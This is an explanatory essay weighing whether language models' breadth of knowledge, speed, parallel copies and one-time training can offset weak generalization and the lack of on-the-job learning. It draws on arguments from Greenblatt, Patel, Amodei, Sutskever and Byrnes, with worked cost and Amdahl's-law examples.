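# Can breadth, speed and parallel copies make up for poor generalization in automating work?

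## What the question asks and the terms it uses

Large language models are programs trained on very large collections of text and other examples to write prose and code and to answer questions. Companies increasingly run them as agents, which work through a task over many steps with tools such as a browser, a spreadsheet or a code editor. One model can answer questions about the law and accounting rules of nearly every country and write code in most programming languages. Yet a client may correct the model because her firm books deposits in an unusual way, and the next day it may make the same mistake for another client in the same trade. A junior accountant with a tiny fraction of the model's breadth would probably need to be corrected only once.

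This happens because developers usually fix a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that store what it has learned, when training ends. Every later user gets that frozen version. According to the textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, it does well on patterns close to its training data and adapts poorly to anything else. A user's correction lasts only as long as the conversation, unless someone puts it into a file that the model reads later or into a later round of training.

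Despite this weakness, the model has more knowledge than any person, works faster, and runs in many copies that all share what it learned in one training run. Forecasts of how much work AI will take over depend heavily on whether these strengths can substitute for the accountant's way of learning.

### Generalization, sample efficiency and skill integration

Generalization means performing well in situations that differ from those in training. Researchers call a case that resembles the training examples "in distribution" and a case that doesn't "out of distribution". In the textbook's example, a model trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, to name objects will classify a leopard-print sofa as a leopard because its training photographs included no sofas.

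Sample efficiency is how little data or practice a learner needs to become competent at something new. The essay *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* compares a teenager, who learns to drive in under 100 hours, with the cars of the robotaxi company Waymo, which have logged millions. It also calls sample efficiency a crude label for a tangle of capabilities. That seems fair, because learning a fact, a motor skill and a client's taste may have little in common.

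Skill integration is combining separately learned skills to do a task that needs several at once. A model may read a lease correctly and calculate depreciation correctly, but still miss that a clause in the lease changes the depreciation.

These abilities can improve separately. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that recent models got better mainly because developers gave them more and better data, and he doubts that sample efficiency in training has risen much. If he is right, models now fail on fewer tasks because fewer tasks lie outside their training, and they may handle the tasks that still do no better than before. A customer can't tell broader training from better generalization until the model meets a task outside its training.

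Integration is harder to fix with data. The combination of skills in the lease problem may be out of distribution even if each part is in distribution. A set of 1,000 skills contains 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. Most of those combinations are useless, but there are still too many useful ones for anyone to write examples of them all, so some of the ability to combine skills has to come from the model itself.

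### Crystallized and fluid ability

Psychologists distinguish crystallized ability, which is skill stored from past training, from fluid ability, which is skill at working out something new. The two tend to go together in people. People have only a few decades to study and remember only part of what they learn, so someone who has mastered law, accounting and programming almost certainly learned each one quickly. Employers rely on this when they use exam results to judge how a candidate will handle work the exam didn't cover.

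Neither limit applies to models. Patel estimates that a frontier model trains on close to a million times as much text as a person sees before adulthood, so it can learn a great deal even if it learns slowly. He imagines a person who had to read every public repository on GitHub, the site where programmers share code, before becoming a competent developer. Nobody would pay to train that person, but a model can do all that reading and then serve everyone. Passing the bar exam is therefore weaker evidence about a model than about a law graduate.

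The two abilities overlap, since habits such as checking one's work or trying a simple case first are stored skills that help with new problems. Duration also matters, because a model can work out an unfamiliar puzzle within one session, using the information in front of it, and still be unable to get better at a job over six months.

The strength and the weakness may have a common cause. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, relates Neil Lawrence's argument that people take in and give out information so slowly that they have to form compact, abstract models of the world. A machine without that bottleneck may never need such models, and so may never form them. Training on human writing seems to pass on some human abstractions, but the report leaves open whether it passes on enough.

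### The four advantages

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which a reading group summarized in *Superintelligence 5*, describes three ways a machine mind could be better than a human one. A speed superintelligence does what a person does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds and suits work that divides into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice can't do at all. Poor generalization is a shortfall in quality, so in Bostrom's terms the question is whether speed and numbers can make up for it. Bostrom thought the three forms differ in "direct reach", the tasks each is good at, but have the same "indirect reach", because each could eventually produce the others. The argument for automating AI research first similarly relies on one kind of advantage producing another.

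The security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders offer a more practical list in *Where AI Provides Value* (2025): speed, scale, scope and sophistication (how many interacting factors a system can take into account). They argue that an AI can replace a person without being more accurate. Where speed or scale was the bottleneck, the AI only has to be good and fast, or adequate and available everywhere. It adds little where neither was the bottleneck, which they suggest may explain why people dislike customer-service chatbots.

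For the present question four advantages matter, and they don't line up exactly with either list.

**Breadth of knowledge.** Schneier and Sanders observe that employers often struggle to find a programmer who also knows their trade. A model usually has some knowledge of both. Breadth can replace a search, a call to another department or much of a newcomer's initial reading. It can also make a new problem familiar, since somebody has often solved a similar one. It can't supply facts missing from the training data, such as why a client left her last accountant or which of two ledgers the owner trusts.

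**Serial speed** is how fast one copy gets through steps that must happen in order. Genewein and colleagues note that current models take in several books in seconds. A person reading 250 words a minute needs more than five hours for one book of 80,000 words. Their report also cites an AI translation of Bun, a 500,000-line software project, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. A typist entering a line every ten seconds, without pausing to think, would need about 1,400 hours, or 35 working weeks. The Bun figure is for a whole system, so it may reflect many copies working in parallel as well as the speed of each one. Speed lets a model draft, test and redo a piece of work many times before a person has finished once. It doesn't shorten the wait for a client's reply or a three-day experiment, and it is little use if every draft repeats the same misunderstanding.

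**Parallel copies** are many instances of one trained model working at the same time. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI's research organization now logs 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour, and that a growing number of its researchers run four or more agents at once. A researcher at the 90th percentile uses more than $7,000 of AI a day at list prices.

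Copies can replace headcount where decomposition works, meaning a task can be split into parts for separate agents. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of looking up a single fact online, which mostly can't be split. A person running at ten times normal speed finds the fact ten times sooner, but ten people searching side by side find it only a little sooner. Splitting a task also has a handoff cost, which is the information and accuracy lost when one agent passes unfinished work to another. The scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions and coordinates its copies, can reduce this loss. When the copies all attempt the same problem, they need a checker, which is a test, program or person that can verify whether a piece of work is correct. Copies of one model also share its blind spots, while a team of people with different backgrounds may not all have the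 same ones.

**Training once for many uses.** A developer pays to train a skill once and then uses it in every copy. Patel points out that training can be extremely wasteful and still profitable because its cost is spread over billions of sessions. If teaching a model a skill costs $10 million, a skill used a million times costs $10 per use, while one client's private procedure that comes up 100 times costs $100,000 per use. Training once can therefore make up for poor sample efficiency in common skills, but it does much less for rare ones.

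Shared memory, meaning the notes, files and parameter updates that pass one copy's experience to the others, could extend this advantage to what copies learn after release. Genewein and colleagues write that in principle digital systems can copy their memories without loss and identical instances can pool the raw learning signal. They add that a record of another agent's decisions may lack the causal information needed to learn how to decide. The model with the two clients lacked continual learning, which is lasting improvement from experience gained after deployment. Notes can have a similar effect only when they contain the right lesson and the model finds it at the right moment.

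### Amdahl's law

Suppose an AI does most of a job very fast and leaves the rest to a person. The computer architect Gene Amdahl made the relevant argument about processors in 1967. If a fraction *f* of the original working time becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays as it was, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

If 90% of a ten-hour job is done 100 times faster, those nine hours shrink to about five and a half minutes, but the tenth hour remains, so the whole job runs about 9 times faster. Even infinite speed on that 90% would make the job only 10 times faster. Raising the share to 99%, with the speedup still at 100, makes it about 50 times faster. Past a certain point, covering more of the job helps far more than doing the covered part faster, and generalization affects how much a model can cover. The formula also assumes that someone does the remaining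 hour; if the model can't and no person is available, the job stays unfinished.

The economist Karthik Tadepalli makes a similar distinction in a model of AI research, in GovAI's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). The model separates the share of research tasks that AIs can perform from their output per unit of computing on tasks already automated. In the model, self-sustaining acceleration requires both to rise fast enough, and neither can substitute for the other.

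Amdahl's law treats the parts of a job as fixed, but firms can change them. Schneier and Sanders note that high-frequency trading is a different kind of trading, not just a faster version of the old kind. Being able to do much more work can also reduce the need for good judgment. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026; SWE means software engineering), Ryan Greenblatt describes automating small research projects with models that had poor taste. Greenblatt often compensated by making them do the project much more thoroughly, though this meant more low-value work. How well this works beyond small projects is an empirical question.

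### Three standards of matching people

A forecast that AI will match people at some kind of work can refer to different standards. The least demanding is completing a task that someone has specified. Two common measures of this are the time horizon and the automation rate. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which an AI succeeds at a stated rate. The automation rate is the share of projects on which evaluators judge AI work at least as good as a paid professional's. Both depend heavily on which tasks the evaluators choose, and the time horizon also depends on the success rate required. In March 2026 Greenblatt tentatively put the 50% time horizon of public models at between a month and several years for software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, and thought the 90% horizon was much lower.

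Filling a job takes more than completing separate tasks. An employee handles a stream of tasks that nobody fully specified, decides which ones matter, and gets better at them by working in a particular office. An AI could complete nearly every task in an accountant's week when given each one separately, and still be unable to do the job if it couldn't carry over what it learned from one day to the next.

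Parity is the point at which AIs working alone would produce as much in a whole field as humans working without recent AI. Under the forecaster Ajeya Cotra's version, which Greenblatt adopts, a field reaches parity when it would be better off firing all its people than going back to the AI of 2020. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a similar standard for a single occupation. Its "Automated Coder" milestone is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AIs for software engineering.

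People can still be useful at parity. Greenblatt reserves "full automation" for the point at which firing everyone would slow the work by only about 5%. Parity also doesn't require an AI that can fill every post. Where output adds up, as with pages of routine translation, volume might bring a field to parity while its hardest posts still need people. Volume helps less in drug development, where one missing piece can stop everything. Speed and copies probably help least with the standard of filling a job, which is the standard most people have in mind when they worry about their own jobs.

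### Three answers

One answer is that breadth, speed and parallel copies are enough, because training can cover most paid work and, as Greenblatt has argued, broad stored skill already compensates for weak fluid ability. Another is that most work requires learning on the job, so AIs will fill few jobs until they can learn from their own experience about as efficiently as people do. The third answer, which Patel moved to in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), is that AIs only need to automate AI research first, because automated researchers could then build systems that match human experts in every other field.

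## The case that breadth, speed and copies are enough

Ryan Greenblatt, whose writing supplies much of the case that breadth, speed and copies are enough, accepts that models generalize poorly. In 2026 Greenblatt argued that models were not very "smart" yet and compensated with very broad knowledge and strong rules of thumb, most of which worked only in the field where the model had learned them. Greenblatt still expected AIs to take over AI research completely within about five and a half years, and gave a one-in-four chance that it would take less than two and a half. Greenblatt expected those AIs to handle new problems better than the models of 2026 but still be much better at some tasks than others, with heavy training on research tasks compensating for much of the remaining weakness.

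### Why mediocre judgment might do

The optimism rests on the view that research is mostly routine work. In the Redwood Research essay on large software tasks, Greenblatt wrote that a lot of current AI progress comes from fairly uninteresting work that doesn't need clever ideas. Very fast engineers would therefore speed it up a great deal, even if they were unremarkable at making good calls when the right choice isn't obvious. With moderate improvement, AIs might resemble such engineers. People would still supply ideas and some of the judgment, while the AIs ran large parts of a project alone, perhaps for the equivalent of months.

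Greenblatt thought taste carried over poorly from one field to another, and came either from general pretraining or from practice in the field itself. Developers can still improve a model's taste by training it in more fields. Knowledge can also partly substitute for taste. Greenblatt credited the models' skill at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities partly to their extensive knowledge of the subject. In large software projects, they could recover from bad decisions by testing and repairing their work. But matching the research taste of top experts seemed at least several years away.

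In *My picture of the present in AI*, written in early April 2026, Greenblatt guessed that AI tools helped engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic as much as working 1.6 times faster would. Many individual tasks took only a third to a tenth of the time they used to. But engineers had also shifted towards work that suits AI, some of it of low value, so task-by-task comparisons overstate the benefit. He estimated that AI progress as a whole was only 1.15 to 1.2 times faster, because engineering is just part of the labour, better algorithms also require computing power for experiments, and some progress comes from larger training runs and more data. By Amdahl's formula, that overall speedup is roughly what we would expect if engineering took up 35 to 45% of the total time.

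Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had given Patel nearly the same figure in a February interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026). He put the total speedup from coding models at 15 to 20%, up from perhaps 5% six months earlier. Both figures are guesses, and stronger models have come out since.

### Why wasteful training can pay

Teaching a model these field-specific heuristics takes far more training than would be reasonable for a person. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel describes what goes into a single office skill, such as turning old documents into polished Word files. At least hundreds of experts write example solutions and grading rubrics, and the model may attempt each practice problem hundreds or thousands of times, where a student would attempt it once or twice. Patel doubts how far this method can go, but he accepts that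 such inefficient training can be worth the cost when it is spread over billions of sessions.

Let *C* be the cost of teaching a model a task, and *v* the value it saves each time someone uses it. The training pays for itself after

*n* = *C* / *v*

uses. To take purely illustrative numbers, if *C* is $50 million and *v* is $5, then *n* is 10 million. A million office workers who each hand over the task once a day would get there in ten working days. After a billion uses, the training has cost five cents per use.

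By comparison, a clerk who does the same task 20 times a day, 220 days a year, for 40 years does it 176,000 times. At $5 each, that work is worth $880,000, so it wouldn't make sense to spend more than that on teaching her. A developer can spend more than 50 times as much on the model.

Judging by real prices, $50 million may be high for one task. For a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI companies and their suppliers about the market for reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Suppliers sell practice tasks for $200 to $2,000 each, and simulated workplaces, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program or of the messaging service Slack, for about $20,000 to $300,000. Computing adds an estimated $2,400 per task.

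Suppose an office procedure requires one expensive simulation and 1,000 practice tasks at $2,000 each. Then *C* is $4.7 million, and at $5 per use the break-even point is 940,000 uses. A modest version, with a $20,000 simulation and 200 tasks at $200 each, costs $540,000 and breaks even after 108,000 uses. The number of practice tasks a procedure needs is unknown and surely varies a lot. But Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on such environments in a year, which would cover about 210 procedures of the expensive kind.

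The value *v* must be net of the cost of running the model. Epoch AI points out in an essay on these running costs that a developer can't spread them over more users, as it can with training costs. If a use saves $5 of labour but takes $2 of computing, *v* is $3 and the break-even point in the $50 million example rises to 16.7 million uses. If it takes $6 of computing, no number of uses is enough to break even. Epoch AI also argues that the price of any given capability falls fast, so a task that loses money one year may be profitable the next.

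Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Train once, deploy many*, go further and argue that AI has increasing returns to scale. Let *T* be the computing power that goes into training and *I* the computing power that goes into running copies. They assume that twice as many copies produce twice as much. They also assume that a developer can cut training by a factor of *x* and keep output the same by multiplying running power by *x*^*c*, where *c* is somewhere around 1. Now shrink training to a single unit. The developer must multiply *I* by *T*^*c* to compensate, so output is proportional to

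*I* × *T*^*c*

With *c* = 1, doubling both quantities gives four times the output. A firm that doubles its human staff gets twice as many people of about the same ability, whereas an AI company that doubles its chips can run twice as many copies and also make each one better.

The trade-off between computing power used to train models and computing power used to run them only holds over a few orders of magnitude. The Epoch AI essay sets aside how extra output might lower prices. The assumption about copies is also generous, because it fits a million separate expense reports much better than one report split among a million copies.

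### Bringing routine work into distribution

This arithmetic favours common tasks, and defenders of the first answer think common tasks are most of what employees do. An accountant or analyst spends most of the week applying known methods to familiar kinds of cases. Many employees who do reason from scratch could do as well or better by drawing on an enormous memory of past cases. Even outstanding scientists spend much of their time setting up experiments and fixing code.

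Developers can bring such tasks into distribution with enough examples and practice, but only if the model already succeeds occasionally. Reinforcement learning compares better attempts with worse ones, so the model learns nothing from a task it always fails. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a starting success rate of at least 2 or 3%. Once the rate reaches about 70%, a developer may drop the task and move on to harder ones. Developers started with mathematics and coding because the answers are easy to check, but the interviewees reported rapid growth in training tasks based on ordinary office work, such as filing expense reports, updating customer records and making slides.

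Two Anthropic researchers, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, made the boldest claim in a May 2025 interview with Patel. Douglas said existing algorithms could automate white-collar work given enough of the right data, even if algorithms never improved again. Bricken thought automation would be worthwhile even if developers had to teach the model each task separately. Their reason was the size of the wage bill. Patel has since put the world's wages at more than $50 trillion. One-thousandth of that is $50 billion, which would be enough to teach a thousand tasks at $50 million each.

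Neither of them expected to need that approach. Douglas thought training on a wide enough range of tasks would produce general skill. He called a drop-in white-collar worker very likely within two years (by May 2027) and close to certain within five.

Patel points out that studying models can't settle how much of a job is routine, because that depends on the job. He accepts the point about common tasks but thinks many occupations, including software engineering, bring unfamiliar problems every day.

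### Learning to run a restaurant

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has pressed Greenblatt on how peculiar this way of learning is. Byrnes said that when people who expect language models to lead to general AI are asked how such a system would learn to run a restaurant, they tend to describe a research project. Developers would gather a giant set of emails and files from successful restaurateurs to train the model on, or build a simulated restaurant for it to practise in. No restaurant owner has ever learned the trade like that. The project might be slow or expensive, and it might be impossible if nobody had recorded the right data.

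Greenblatt agreed the difference is real but doubted that it changes the outcome much. Greenblatt argued that people would also benefit from building themselves training data for hard tasks, especially if they could "learn once, deploy many" as models do, and suspected that people do too little of this even now.

Suppose a restaurateur could spend $1 million on a simulator that taught her to earn an extra $10,000 a year per restaurant. With one restaurant, she would need 100 years to recover the money. If she could copy herself into 10,000 restaurants, she would recover it in about four days. A way of learning that looks bizarre for one person can therefore be sensible for anyone with enough copies, whether or not they learn slowly.

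Byrnes also dislikes the term "sample efficiency" because people often do things nobody has done before, for which there are no samples. Greenblatt answered that one can still compare how much a person and an AI learn from the same data, including what they pick up on the job.

The reply about copies addresses cost much better than it addresses missing data. If no restaurant recorded why the owner dropped a dish or stopped trusting a supplier, running more copies of the model won't recover the reason. Somebody would have to collect that information, or let the system run real restaurants and learn from the results. Greenblatt also expected that an AI with fully human-level abilities could learn something as easy as running a restaurant without a special project. That may be right, but it is a prediction about a better learner, which the first answer was not supposed to need.

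### Amodei's version

Amodei relies less on covering tasks one at a time. In the February interview he called the gap in sample efficiency a puzzle, but guessed that it probably doesn't matter. He places model training somewhere between human evolution and human learning, because a model, unlike a baby, starts from random numbers.

Amodei's main evidence is the history of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI trained GPT-1, an early language model, on a narrow collection of fiction, and it generalized badly. GPT-2, its successor, was trained on pages from across the web and could do things nobody had taught it. Given a list of house sizes and prices, it would continue the pattern, in effect a rough linear regression. Amodei expects reinforcement learning to go the same way as developers move from contest mathematics to code and then to many other tasks. On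 this account, a practice task that involves Slack is mainly there to help the model generalize, rather than to teach it Slack.

The other half of Amodei's case is in-context learning, a model's ability to learn from the material in front of it during a session. He compared this to human learning on the job, but said it is a little weaker and shorter-term. A model can take in around a million words at once, which would take a person more than eight full working days to read. He gave the example of a company's code, which a new engineer takes six months to get to know but a model can simply read. Patel objected that few other jobs have so much of what a newcomer needs written down in one place.

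Amodei said these two abilities "may just be enough" to produce a "country of geniuses in a data center". He was more confident that they would get a large part of the way there and generate trillions of dollars in revenue without continual learning. He gave the "country of geniuses" a 90% chance of arriving within ten years, and had a 50/50 hunch that it would arrive within one to three. His one fundamental doubt was about work that is hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel.

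He thought continual learning, which Anthropic is working on, had a good chance of arriving within a year or two. But he has also seen an advantage in doing without it. While the parameters stay fixed, every copy is the same agent, which makes it easier to keep the copies behaving as intended.

Anthropic spent more cautiously than these forecasts might suggest. Fortune (2026) reported that the company was committing less to data centres than its largest rivals because, by Amodei's account, even a slight miscalculation could ruin it. He attributed the risk to uncertainty about how fast customers would adopt the technology, and expressed much less doubt about the technology itself. Slow adoption is also a problem for the amortization argument, because a task that a model could do but that firms haven't yet handed over adds nothing to *n*.

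### Tasks that only one firm has

The economic case requires tasks to recur in a form similar enough for one round of training to cover them all. An insurer might settle one kind of claim by its own rules 2,000 times a year. A model trained on those rules would save the insurer $5 per claim, or $10,000 a year. The table compares this with a task that a whole profession shares; all figures are illustrative.

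| Case | Cost of teaching (*C*) | Net saving per use (*v*) | Break-even uses (*n*) | Uses per year | Time to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task common to a profession | $50 million | $5 | 10 million | 100 million | 5 weeks |
| The insurer's task, same training effort | $50 million | $5 | 10 million | 2,000 | 5,000 years |
| The insurer's task, modest training effort | $540,000 | $5 | 108,000 | 2,000 | 54 years |
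| The insurer's task, written instructions | $500 | $4.90 | about 100 | 2,000 | 19 days |

If the insurer wants its money back within three years, it can spend $30,000. At Barber and Denain's prices, a practice task costs $2,600 to $4,400, including computing. The budget would therefore cover six to eleven tasks and leave nothing for a simulated office, whereas a new clerk might learn the rules in an afternoon.

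Some private tasks are still worth the expense, because the return is the number of uses multiplied by the value of each. A bank that handled ten million unusual transactions a year could recover $50 million in that year if it saved $5 on each. So could a drug company that ran a proprietary analysis 1,000 times and saved $50,000 on each run. Most firms have far less volume, and Patel argues in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that people underrate how much of most jobs depends on company-specific skills.

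The best reply is that very little of the insurer's task is unique. Reading a policy, checking dates and drafting a letter are much the same everywhere, and ordinary training can cover them. The insurer's local rules remain, but if a clerk can write them out for $500 and the model can read them each time for ten cents, the insurer breaks even in under three weeks. This adds prices to Amodei's point about in-context learning, and it makes the first answer look far stronger than training alone does. It works only if someone can put the rules into words and the model applies them correctly, including in cases the clerk didn't think of.

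Private training could also become much cheaper. Douglas told Patel in 2025 that models would probably become superb at Patel's podcast work if someone built a training loop around his feedback, but that a single customer had no way to do this. If AIs could write the practice tasks and graders, and *C* fell to $5,000, the insurer would break even in six months.

Developers might instead train models on the general skill of learning how a new firm works from a few documents and corrections. Every firm needs that skill, so the training cost would be spread as widely as any other. But a model with that skill would be able to learn on the job, at least to a degree, so the first answer would work because the model had gained the ability that critics say is missing.

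## The case that most work requires learning on the job

Dwarkesh Patel began to doubt that fixed models could do most jobs after trying to use them in his own business. By June 2025, when he published an essay about this (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025), he had spent more than 100 hours building tools to tidy up automatic transcripts, pick clips to post and help him write. Models should be very good at these short, text-in, text-out tasks, but he rated them five out of ten. That still impressed him, but the models didn't improve with practice, while his human editors had become extremely good by noticing small things about what the audience liked and what excited him. He could only rewrite a model's instructions, which never produced the same kind of improvement.

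Models did learn within a session. When Patel wrote an essay with one, its early suggestions were bad, but after he rewrote a paragraph and showed it the result, it could do a good job on the next. By the following session it had lost all of this. Summaries didn't fully solve the problem. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, condenses long sessions into a summary, and afterwards it would often undo an optimization it had worked out with Patel, because the summary left out the reason for the change.

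The essay was partly a reply to Bricken's claim that white-collar work could be automated even if AI progress stalled. Patel guessed that if it did, less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear. A model could already rewrite his transcripts, but he still paid a person to do it.

### Training in skills one at a time

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel also pointed to the money that AI companies spend on training models in one office skill after another. He argued that this spending would be pointless if a model that learns like a person were close, because people don't practice every program they might one day need. But if no such model was close, he argued, then neither was artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as AI able to automate about 95% of knowledge-work jobs.

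This doesn't quite follow, because training for a common task can pay for itself within weeks, so it would be worth doing even if a better learner made it obsolete a year later. Patel accepts that it makes sense to teach browser use once instead of in every office. The spending suggests that companies didn't expect a humanlike learner within months, but it is weak evidence about whether they expected one within five years.

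Patel's other example is harder to answer. At a dinner, a biologist described looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or just looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem and that training a model for it would be easy. Patel argued that it isn't worthwhile to build a training pipeline for the way one lab prepares its slides, and then another for the lab's next small task. A job involves perhaps a hundred such judgments a day, and they change from day to day. Employers value people partly because people can learn to make these judgments without a pipeline.

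Patel also rejected the idea that firms are just slow to adopt new technology. Borrowing a comparison from Steven Byrnes, he noted that skilled, enterprising immigrants fit into an economy almost at once. He argued that a truly humanlike AI should be easier to take on than an immigrant, since it could read a company's files in minutes and a firm could copy one that had already proved itself. The comparison is fair with respect to learning, but immigrants also arrive in workplaces designed for people, where everyone knows how to give them instructions and whom to blame for mistakes.

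### The saxophone

Patel's best-known illustration, from *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026), is a line of students who have never played the saxophone. Each student reads the notes left by the earlier ones, tries to play, and adds notes on what happened. However long the line, Patel says, no text they could write would let a new student play well on her first attempt, because at some point the experience has to get into somebody's brain. He thinks the same is true of many workplace skills, and that models passing files from session to session therefore won't be able to do whole jobs as well as people.

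Someone might answer that a model doesn't need notes if it can keep the experience itself. Patel considers this idea in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026). If a new employee takes six months to become useful, perhaps those six months could fit into the model's context window, the material it can process at once.

Patel's main objection is the amount of memory required. A model stores intermediate results for each token (a word or piece of a word) that it reads. For Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, Patel puts this at 320 kilobytes per token. Training stored only about 0.075 bits per token of training text in the model's parameters, about 35 million times less. A million tokens of context would take up 320 gigabytes, more than twice the size of the model. An hour of video is roughly a million tokens, so six months of working days, or about 1,000 hours,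 would need 320 terabytes if all of it were kept in context as video. That is close to a worst case, since much office work is text and newer designs store less per token. Patel also thinks people learn well partly because they keep a few lessons and forget the details.

So Patel wants the lessons to go into the model's parameters. But ordinary training updates need far more data than one job provides. Cursor Tab, a tool that predicts a programmer's next edit, does learn from use, but it gets more than 400 million requests a day and uses them all to learn one thing, which edits people accept. He therefore sees continual learning and sample efficiency as largely one problem.

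He doesn't consider it hopeless. In one method he describes, on-policy self-distillation, developers train the model to make the predictions it would make if it still had a whole session's experience in its context. They don't need a checker to grade the outcome, but the model must have learned the right things during the session.

### Sutskever's two students

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, made a broader claim about models in a November 2025 interview with Patel. He was trying to explain why they did so well on hard tests while their economic effect lagged far behind, and he said that they "generalize dramatically worse than people". In his example, a user asks a model to fix a bug and it introduces a second one. When the user points that out, the model brings back the first.

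Sutskever suspected that the tests were part of the cause. Companies choose what to include in reinforcement learning, and because they want good scores when they release a model, they take inspiration from the tests. This matters mainly if skills carry over badly to other tasks, because scores then rise much more than ordinary work improves.

Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, solves every available problem and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel agreed that the second would probably have the better career. Sutskever said models are like the first student but more so, since developers collect every competition problem ever set and then generate more.

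As with the bar exam, a high score is weaker evidence of a model's ability than of a person's, but that doesn't mean the practice did harm. An employer can't give the first student another 10,000 hours of practice in each of a thousand other subjects, but a developer can do something like that for a model. People who favour the first answer are therefore troubled by the student analogy only where the work keeps moving outside those subjects.

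Sutskever also considered whether people learn quickly only because evolution prepared them. He found this plausible for vision and movement, but much less so for mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have shaped. People still learn those reliably, so he concluded that they may have a better method of learning. He said he had ideas about this method but couldn't discuss them, so the most important part of his case has not been tested in public.

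No person knows how to do every job, and people manage by learning as they go. So he imagines releasing something like a brilliant, eager 15-year-old that doesn't know very much but can learn to be a programmer or a doctor.

### Why Byrnes thinks more of the same won't help

Patel and Sutskever mostly describe models as much worse learners than people. Byrnes thinks models don't do this kind of learning at all once training ends. In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (March 2026), he separates information (keeping track of what's going on) from knowledge (which includes new ways of thinking about the world). Longer context windows and better notes help with information. But he argues that no system of notes could replace the 20 years in which a 15-year-old becomes a world expert, and that no context window could turn GPT-2 into GPT-5.

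Byrnes imagines training a model on text with all linear algebra removed, then putting linear algebra textbooks in its context window. He predicts that it would fail at tricky questions the books don't answer directly. Almost every sentence in those books relates one unfamiliar concept to another, so a person would also be lost at first. After some weeks of study, her brain would have changed and the sentences would make sense to her, but the model's parameters would stay the same.

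Byrnes's technical reason is that a model processes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. He doubts there are enough layers to build up, from nothing, an understanding of matrices, then matrix multiplication, then eigenvectors. The model can write notes as it goes, but he regards these as more pages of the textbook, which it must again interpret from scratch.

A commenter on the post disagreed, arguing that a model that writes out its reasoning can work out one step, put it into words that suit its own way of reading, and start the next step from there. The commenter added that training could reward the model for doing this well. Byrnes replied that textbooks already contain good explanations, and that the problem is the number of steps needed to understand any of them. Nobody had run the experiment at the time, so both relied on assumptions about what models can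 do internally.

Byrnes concedes a lot to breadth. He thinks a person who had read two billion lines of code, which would take about a century of reading day and night, could do programming tasks that take others eight hours just by recombining what she already knew. Because he distinguishes this from learning something new, he doesn't think more copies could make up for an inability to learn. He argues that a group of human geniuses sealed away for 100 years would emerge with new sciences. Future language models might match what such a group does in one minute, he says, but he doesn't believe a longer context window would let them match what it does in 100 years.

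Most jobs are much less demanding, however. An accountant who joins a new firm already understands deposits, ledgers and tax, and most of what she has to learn is information in Byrnes's sense. His argument applies most directly to inventing new fields, and it applies to ordinary jobs only to the extent that learning a workplace also requires learning new ways to think, as it may for a podcast editor.

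Greenblatt takes nearly the opposite view of human learning. In a comment on the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Greenblatt guessed that people learn on the job mainly by noticing when something went well or badly and adjusting, which is roughly what reinforcement learning does. Models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each adjustment, but Greenblatt considers these differences of degree, and both are shrinking. Extra computing power and practice can make up for some of the gap if Greenblatt is right, but not if Byrnes is, however much a developer spends.

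### The argument and the replies to it

Despite these differences, the three critics support much the same argument:

1. Most jobs depend on a lot of local knowledge about a particular firm, client or project.
2. Developers can't train this knowledge into a model beforehand.
3. Nobody can write all of it down for the model to read.
4. So a model that doesn't learn from its own experience can't hold most jobs.

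Greenblatt agreed with much of Patel's essay but thought that something other than an inability to learn on the job limits AI at most useful tasks. In June 2025, models couldn't match a software engineer who had three hours, and Greenblatt thought this was because they were bad at acting as agents or simply got confused. The much longer time horizons that Greenblatt estimated in March 2026 support this view, since models reached them without learning from one job to the next. But those estimates apply to tasks with a clear goal and a way to test the result, whereas Patel's editors had to find out what the goal was.

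**Training beforehand.** Greenblatt also thought that simple fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) with a bit of reinforcement learning would solve Patel's podcast problems. He thought an AI could probably run the training loop, and that companies just hadn't turned this into an easy product. This seems right for transcripts, since a podcast with a long back catalogue has plenty of automatic transcripts that an editor has cleaned up, and each one can serve as a training example, whereas the biologist has no such archive for her lab's next task.

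Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, added in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that people take a lot of training too. An American doctor needs a college degree, four years of medical school and about four years of residency. Mowshowitz accepted an AI model's estimate that people spend an hour learning for every two hours they work, and do a little less than half of that learning on the job. Most of the rest is general education, which models already have plenty of. The dispute is about the on-the-job share, a bit under half an hour for every two hours of work.

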